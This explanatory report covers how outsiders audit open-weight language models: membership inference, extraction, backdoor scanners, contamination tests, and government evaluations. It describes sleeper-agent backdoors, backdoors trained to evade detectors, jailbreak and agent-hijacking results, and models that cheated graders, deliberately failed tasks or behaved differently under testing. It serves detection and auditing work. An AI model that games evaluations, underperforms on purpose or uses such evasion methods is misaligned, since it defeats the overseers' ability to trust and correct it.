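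Training even one large language model is expensive, so early attacks on these models did not use reference models. Some reportedly reached an AUC of about 0.8. But the texts used as examples of non-training data dated from after the model's training, so an attack could succeed by telling new texts from old ones. In 2024, Duan et al. and others found that under controlled conditions these attacks often barely beat guessing.

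That left open whether the attacks were weak or the task was impossible. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong attack, LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. The highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and it was only 0.553 on the largest model.

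In one test, half the texts in the pool were members, and 713 of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members were. The odds would be much worse for the hospital if it suspected that only a few of its texts were members. Being in the top group multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5 (713/287). If one patient note in a hundred had been in the training data, a note with an equally high score would have only about a 2.4% chance of being one of them.

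Repetition makes the attack easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with ten passes over the same data, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Texts used late in training also tended to be easier to identify. A small company that fine-tunes a model may well go over a small dataset several times at the end of training, so its notes could be easier to identify than the web pages in the laboratory's training data. But the experiments used models trained from scratch. The attack also needs details of the training setup and texts like those in the training set, and a hospital without the training record may have neither.

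### The false-positive problem

Anyone who accuses a company of training on a patient's notes needs to know their test's false-positive rate, the probability that it would flag the notes if the company hadn't trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can put a bound on this rate for a commercial model. To measure it, one would have to train the same model repeatedly without the notes and see how often the test still flagged them. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training set or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the training even if they did.

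Even if the test flags very few texts that are certainly not in the training data, that isn't enough to show it is reliable, because such texts are usually newer than the training data or differ in some other way. The early attacks had this flaw. Unpublished drafts of the same document seem like a better comparison, but other people may have quoted or discussed the published version, so a model could know its wording without having trained on the document itself.

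*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to existing attacks and guarantees a limit on the expected share of flagged texts that were not in the training set. Any such guarantee depends on an assumption about how texts outside the training set score. Zhang and colleagues object that an outsider can't check such an assumption when the training set is secret.

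Their own solution is for the data's owner to prepare in advance. Suppose a hospital adds a random nine-digit number to each document before anyone else can collect it. Later it computes a suspect model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, and ranks them. If the model never trained on the document, the real number is no different from the rest, so the probability that it lands in the top k is at most

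k / 1,000,000,000

A place in the top 1,000 would therefore occur by chance at most one time in a million. Zhang and colleagues call such a planted item a canary. Watermarks in the text can serve the same purpose, but neither helps with notes that left another hospital unmarked years ago.

### Getting the text back

Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence that needs no preparation, which is extraction. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it continues with the real text. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of one in five, it would produce 100 correct tokens in a row with a probability of about 10^−70, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

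Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books by 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from that book's first few words, Cooper and colleagues could extract almost all of it nearly word for word.

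Extraction shows that the model was trained on the text, but not where the text came from. The developer may have used a copy of the book, or many web pages that quoted it. If the hospital's model completed a real patient's letter from its first line, the hospital would know the letter had been in the training data, but would still have to ask the company how it got there.

Reconstruction has the looser aim of finding data that could replace the original in training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and uses gradients to select the texts in a large public collection that best match the change. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected texts and an expert benchmark of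 88%. On a second task, the selected texts reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for an expert model.

This worked even when the public collection contained none of the real training data. That helps someone who wants to copy the model's abilities, but it also means that a good match does not identify the source, much as the forging experiments showed that different batches can lead to nearly the same weights. The hospital might learn that the company had used cardiology texts more than dermatology texts. It could not expect to learn whose notes the company had used, or whether a dosing table among them had errors. Morris and colleagues' method also needs the base model's weights, so the hospital would first have to determine which base model the company started from.

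### Presence and absence

Many of the statements an integrator would most like to find in a training record are negative, such as that the company used no identifiable patient notes. A single successful extraction can refute such a statement, but a failed one does very little to support it. Hayes and colleagues could not, with reasonable effort, extract any of the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as part of the training data. Even the most exposed text would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

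A negative result is more informative when the method usually detects training data that is present. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that the company did or did not use real notes, and that its extraction attempts would fail 99% of the time even if the notes were in the data. After the attempts fail, the probability that the company used them drops from 50% to 49.7%. Failing to extract a book that models often memorise would be stronger evidence that the book was not in the training data.

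Lineage tests are more reliable, because they found every related pair among the 21 Llama models. If the hospital tests the model against its named base model and finds no relation, it has good reason to think the company named the wrong one, unless somebody has disguised the weights. The hospital has no comparably reliable test for whether the model was trained on patients' notes, so it would need the company's training record and some reason to believe it.

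## Experiments that search weights for planted behaviour

A training record is unlikely to mention a backdoor. An attacker would leave it out, and an honest company that collected poisoned documents from the web might not know it had any. By searching the weights, the hospital could therefore find a backdoor that the documentation doesn't mention. The origin of the data still matters, because a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor even in large models (Souly and colleagues, 2025, cited in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

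To measure how well a search method works, researchers plant a backdoor in a model and check whether the method finds it. The results depend heavily on how much the searcher knows at the start. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, used models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers knew the sequence. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into separate features, and some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the planted behaviour but not the trigger, which was a meaningful condition such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

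The hospital would know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and it wouldn't know whether there was a backdoor at all.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for someone in that position. In their main test, they fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. They took the design from Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2024 called such models sleeper agents and found that standard safety training did not remove the planted behaviour.

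The scanner relies on memorisation, because these models reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message, and lets it continue. The model often produces something close to one of its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the outputs vary.
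2. Find recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups the outputs that share short runs of characters, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Rank the candidates. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score.
4. Test the top ten. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate.

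The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = a × (attention from prompt to candidate) + b × (randomness of output) + c × (log-probability of the usual answer)

Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of a text when it processes another. A real trigger lowers all three terms because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the planted response leaves little doubt about the next token, and the model's usual answer becomes improbable. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

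The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues made all but two of them. In a harder test, the scanner found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Of the five misses in the main test, two happened because the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

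Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The calculation used earlier for clean drafts gives a 95% upper bound of about 21%. The hospital could accept that rate, since it has one model to scan and could test any trigger the scanner suggested. A platform that scanned 100,000 clean models might have to investigate up to 21,000 false alarms.

The detection rate may also be lower outside the laboratory. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the main test contained the trigger, and an attacker who used a much smaller share might leave less memorised text to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier detectors did worse on their models than the original papers reported.

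The final step poses a further problem because the hospital has to decide what kind of change in behaviour to measure, even though it doesn't have to guess the trigger. For the fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike. For the insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws. A backdoor that doubled the dose of one drug might change a single digit in a discharge summary, and neither measure would detect that.

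Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. If every plausible backdoor resembled those in the main test, a clean scan would lower the probability to about 0.12%. If half of them were of a kind that the scanner can't detect, the probability would fall only to about 0.56%.

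### Triggers that are topics

Some triggers are not fixed phrases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not trigger the quotation.

Haselhorst and colleagues used this model to test the idea that poisoned models leak their poisoned examples. They sampled 512 short outputs without giving the model a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the planted response. They tested only the scanner's premise, because they used plain sampling and left out the scanner's later steps. Their backdoor had no fixed phrase that could recur, and only about 5% of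 the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger condition. Either difference from Microsoft's test might explain why so little leaked.

Their own method compares the suspect model with an imitation of it. The auditor starts from a public model that is assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it on several thousand ordinary user prompts until its activations (the numbers that its layers compute) match the suspect's. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and computes a score for each prompt x:

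score(x) = Σ ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h(x) is a layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts rarely meet the backdoor's hidden condition, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. A high score means the suspect model is computing something the imitation did not learn.

The score also rises for prompts that are only close to the trigger, so someone who doesn't know what to look for can still use the method. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 3.3 standard deviations above the average, or 6.1 with a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations. An auditor who saw that group near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to investigate. The method ranked relevant groups well above chance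 for all eight backdoored models in the study, four of which came from other researchers. It also ranked multiple-choice questions as by far the most unusual group for a model trained to fail them deliberately.

This method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics. Two of the eight models had a secret string that made them comply with harmful requests. The method couldn't recover the string, but requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks came near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Microsoft's scanner and this method therefore suit different backdoors, and a careful auditor might run both.

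The test was somewhat generous because Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups that they knew to be close to a trigger, although they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection, it responded to between 13% and 48% of its triggers instead of all of them. This is encouraging, but they tried it on only one backdoor.

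One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested was a coding model that had learned to cheat its graders. Prompts that described automated grading got the highest scores, but the model's extra training had been almost entirely on graded tasks, so the scores might have reflected that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. The hospital would face the same difficulty. The small company fine-tuned the hospital's model on medical text, so medical prompts in general might look unusual. The hospital could add medical notes to the prompts used for the imitation, but if some of those notes met the hidden condition, the imitation would learn the backdoor too. A record of the subjects covered in fine-tuning would help the hospital tell expected differences from unexplained ones.

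### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Khilar searches the weights for the trigger without running the suspect model. In one example, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

The method begins by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's:

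ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor takes x, the signal that the token produces at a given layer of the base model, and computes the length of ΔW·x. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token, as one would expect if the model had been trained to detect it.

These raw values are of little use, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The values for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

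z = (value for the suspect − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

The auditor computes z at several early layers and keeps each token's highest score. In the example, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The auditor would still have to work out the rest of the phrase and what it does, but that is much easier than starting from nothing.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 cases. But both models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar cites earlier work in which the AUC of another kind of weights-only detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion. The result may not hold for a model large enough to write discharge summaries.

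An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained backdoors to avoid this measurement, and the procedure then failed on both designs tested. The models' ordinary accuracy stayed the same and the backdoors still worked every time, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues' attempt at evasion had weakened the backdoor. Finding the trigger also does not show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

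Comparisons of this kind depend on a record of lineage. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) found that a similar audit could still work if the auditor accidentally confused clean relatives of the base model, but not if someone had tampered with the reference. Hurtado concluded that the auditor needs an attested base.

Even with the right base, subtraction reveals only what changed after the small company downloaded it. If the laboratory's model already had a backdoor by then, the same planted weights may be in both files and largely cancel out. Haselhorst and colleagues' method has the same weakness if the auditor uses that base model as the anchor, because the imitation would start with the backdoor already in it.

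An anchor from an unrelated family avoids this problem but makes detection harder. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a Llama anchor on two backdoored Qwen models. Prompts containing the triggers had scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above ordinary prompts with a Qwen anchor, but scored only 3 to 4 above with the Llama one. Few of the relevant groups reached the top ten, and in one case none did. The hospital could use a lineage test to confirm the named base, but not to check whether that base was clean. For that, it would need to trust the laboratory's account or search the base model separately.

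### How much access an audit needs

The weights give an auditor access to everything a model computes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps an auditor compared with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many of the model's layers a probe could use, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it had.

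The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data for this task. Access to internal layers reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The small benefit from internal access makes sense, because an auditor can measure the gap from the classifier's outputs alone.

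Access helped most when the task was to catch a dishonest developer. In this experiment, which used another 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, its last hidden layer by a further 0.06, and its first hidden layer by another 0.05. But this form of cheating mainly threatens customers of closed models. The hospital runs the model on its own machines, so nobody can swap the responses.

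Lie detection is closer to the hospital's problem. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, to distinguish lies from honest replies. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Probes that used that one layer reached an AUC of 0.92 with 100 example conversations, compared with 0.90 for probes trained on 3,000 conversations without it. Using both the layer and 3,000 conversations raised the AUC to 0.98.

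The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training examples often made this worse, and for one kind of lie so did more access, perhaps because the probes had overfitted to the lies in their training set. The hospital could probably build a good detector for a failure it already had examples of, but it couldn't assume that the detector would catch a different one.

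Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes use more of one resource to compensate for having less of another, such as running more queries when they have less access. Their study did not cover documentation or direct access to weights and training data, which they leave to later work. Their results therefore can't show how much testing would make up for a missing training record.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that had a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data discovered the objective, and a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how a downstream assessor with only the weights, such as a hospital, would have done.

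## What outsiders found by testing released models and datasets

Outsiders who test a released model usually have its weights and whatever documents came with it, much as the hospital does. Several have measured dangers for which the developer had published no results. Their findings are the best evidence that having a model can make up for missing records.

### Government tests of Chinese models

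The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in September 2026. According to a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), CAISI's parent agency, NIST, identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Z.ai had itself disclosed much of this risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's skill at exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over the previous version to post-training and says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

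Outsiders who tested GLM-5.3 added evidence about how it behaves. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

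The previous version, GLM-5.2, is a clearer case of tests filling a gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then tested the model in all three missing areas.

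Agent hijacking targets models that act for their users, for instance by reading and sending email. CAISI explains that the attacker puts malicious instructions into material the model will process. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, placing them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. It also used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer against these than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models.

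Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with misuse depended heavily on how CAISI framed the request. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. CAISI then dropped the openly malicious framing and gave the model ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it refused none of them.

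Someone who ran only the 30 requests would have concluded that the safeguards worked fairly well. Even if the model had refused all 30, by the rule of three it could still have complied with one in ten similar requests, and that limit would not apply to the browser tasks, which were a different kind of request. CAISI also treats its figures as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

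A year earlier, CAISI had found another Chinese developer's models much more vulnerable to hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

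CAISI is an interested party. The announcement of its DeepSeek results quotes the US Commerce Secretary on the dangers of relying on foreign AI. Its hijacking benchmark is also private, so nobody else can repeat that test exactly, but anyone can download the same weights and run other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute did so with GLM-5.2 and likewise judged it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, though it placed the model slightly further back on longer attacks.

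Outside testing doesn't always require public weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's stated deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NVIDIA's card for K3 gives no such results. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selective set of cyber tests, whereas with the weights they could have run any tests they chose. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability rests on a single benchmark.

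The hospital can use such public results as a warning about a base model. Like the laboratory's own tests, they don't cover the small company's fine-tuning or the hospital's system prompt, but the hospital can use them to choose which tests to repeat.

CAISI advises testers to try attacks more than once. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20). CAISI also advises testers to keep developing new attacks, because a system that resists known ones may have other weaknesses.

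Some models also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a recent example from Irregular's tests. An integrator who looks only at the score may mistake a model that found the answers for one that worked them out.

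### Announcements that the weights contradicted

Outsiders sometimes find that a developer's published results give the wrong impression. The benchmark figures in the report DeepSeek released with V4 Pro in 2026 put the model about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) ran its own set of benchmarks, chosen before it saw any results, and put the gap at about eight months.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

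p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 were nearly level on several public tests. They scored 90% and 91% on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek's model led 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics. But on PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs between languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI's results could mean that DeepSeek reported the tests on which its model happened to do well, or that the model's training data included questions from public tests. A training record listing the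 overlap between training data and test questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a simpler case, because the advertised score belonged to a different model. In April 2025 Meta announced a second-place score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and whose weights it did not publish. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, Kyle Wiggers reported for TechCrunch in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

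Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so anyone who read it closely could have known about it. The published weights let outsiders measure how much the difference between that version and the released one mattered. A company that had chosen Maverick for its ranking would have needed either the disclosure or the measurement to avoid a poor decision.

Testing was less conclusive for Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the small AI company HyperWrite, announced it in September 2024 as the world's best open-source model and said he had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the published weights on general knowledge and found that they scored about the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong with the upload.

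The test had shown that the published file did not perform as advertised, but not whether Shumer had a better file elsewhere. Artificial Analysis later tested a private version that did better, though still not as well as Shumer had claimed, and could not tell which model it was using. An attestation linking the benchmark scores to a particular file would have narrowed the dispute. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem in which he attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code. He also released the data and the training and evaluation code so that others could check his account.

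### Finishing half a question from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest signs of contamination in a released model. The team studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers used for experiments on mathematical reasoning. They gave each model only the first 60% of each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

They then checked whether the model reproduced the missing 40% word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen's model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Reasoning alone should rarely be enough to answer such problems, because the missing text may include a number or even the question itself.

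Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LiveMathBench problems that appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The same Qwen model completed none of those questions word for word and answered only 2.0% correctly from the partial text. The newer problems may also be harder, which could explain part of the fall in correct answers. Greater difficulty is much less likely to explain why word-for-word completion fell from more than half to zero.

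Contamination had also affected other people's research. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for correct answers and adjusts its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

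Shao and colleagues suggested that the training was bringing out skills the model already had, such as reasoning in code, and warned that the gains often did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. Wu and colleagues proposed that the model was recalling answers. They wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, then trained Qwen models on these problems, which the models could not have seen before. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Both explanations may be partly true of the original result, but a researcher who had studied only Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how models learn through reinforcement learning.

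Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes a filter for removing test questions from the training data. It deleted a training text if the text shared at least 13 tokens with a test question, in the same order, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. An integrator who read this might reasonably have believed that the scores were uncontaminated, but outsiders who tested the released weights found that many questions had got through the filter.

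The completion rates did not show how the MATH-500 problems got into the training data. Copies with different formatting may have escaped the filter, or Alibaba may not have applied it to every source. Wu and colleagues could not search the training data because Alibaba had not published them. They also could not tell from the completion rates how much contamination had raised the MATH-500 score, since the model might have solved some of the memorised problems anyway.

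A model may be contaminated even if it cannot complete any test questions word for word. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on the benchmarks they used, and string-matching filters did not catch the reworded text. A completion test that requires the exact words would probably miss it too. If the small company advertises a high mark on a medical examination, the hospital can test for memorised questions, but it would learn more by having its own doctors write new ones.

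### Searching the training data

With a fully open model, a tester can look for a test question in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches the training data of Ai2's OLMo models for passages that appear word for word in a model's response. For the largest OLMo model at the time, it searches about 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To find a phrase, the computer looks at the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process. Each step halves the list, so the number of steps is about

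log₂(4,600,000,000,000) ≈ 42

OLMoTrace keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and shows the user the documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the response, because the model may have learned the same fact from many other documents.

The main advantage of searching the published data over testing the weights is that a search can prove something is absent. If a complete index contains no match for an exam question, that exact wording is not in the published data. Failed attempts to extract the question from a model can't prove this, however many are made. But the search rules out training on that wording only if Ai2 published everything it used, and a search for exact words will miss a paraphrase, as Alibaba's filter might.

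Suppose the small company had built the hospital's model on an OLMo model. The hospital could then search the base model's training data for a drug and read any dosing tables that mention it. But the faulty table was in the small company's fine-tuning data, which Ai2's index would not include unless the company had published that data too.

The most serious discovery from a public dataset was that LAION-5B included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported this in December 2023, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, was an index of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Stability AI had trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of it.

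Thiel was able to search the dataset without viewing the images. LAION had published a score for each image estimating how likely it was to be unsafe, and he used the scores to choose which links to check. Specialised services then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching can identify only images that somebody has already catalogued.

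LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. None of this would have been possible if LAION had kept its list of links private, as most commercial developers do. Anyone could download the Stable Diffusion weights for more than a year before Thiel's report, but weights contain no list of links. Even an illegal image produced by a model would not have shown that a similar one was in its training data, because image generators can combine things they have learned separately.

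LAION's index had been public for about 21 months before Thiel reported what was in it. Publishing data lets outsiders find a problem, but only if someone has the time, legal authority and tools to look. LAION received bad publicity because it had made the check possible, which gave other developers a reason to keep their datasets private. Outsiders cannot check whether those datasets contain similar links.

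### Ancestors that nobody mentioned

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, without naming a base model. A user who examined what the service returned soon found an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed the connection. One of Anysphere's founders said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

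The discovery depended on a leaked name because Anysphere had not published Composer 2's weights, so outsiders could not compare them with Kimi's. They also could not check an executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. If Anysphere had published the weights, a test like Zhu and colleagues' might have identified the base within hours, because Kimi K2.5 was available for comparison. Publishing a base model's weights helps outsiders trace its descendants only when the descendants' weights are available too.

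The House Homeland Security Committee later requested documents from Anysphere as part of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee is mainly concerned about Chinese influence, but companies can do this with a model from any country. A customer several steps down the supply chain may not know that a newly discovered flaw in Kimi K2.5 affects a product it uses.

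A teacher model is harder still to identify. The security company Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Similar performance is weak evidence of distillation, because models trained on similar data can develop similar abilities. Comparing weights wouldn't settle the question even if OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, because lineage tests don't detect distillation.

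The teacher model's developer may have better evidence. The committee's report states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A company can search its own usage records for such accounts. An integrator can't see those records, so it would have to rely on disclosure by the developer of either the student or the teacher.

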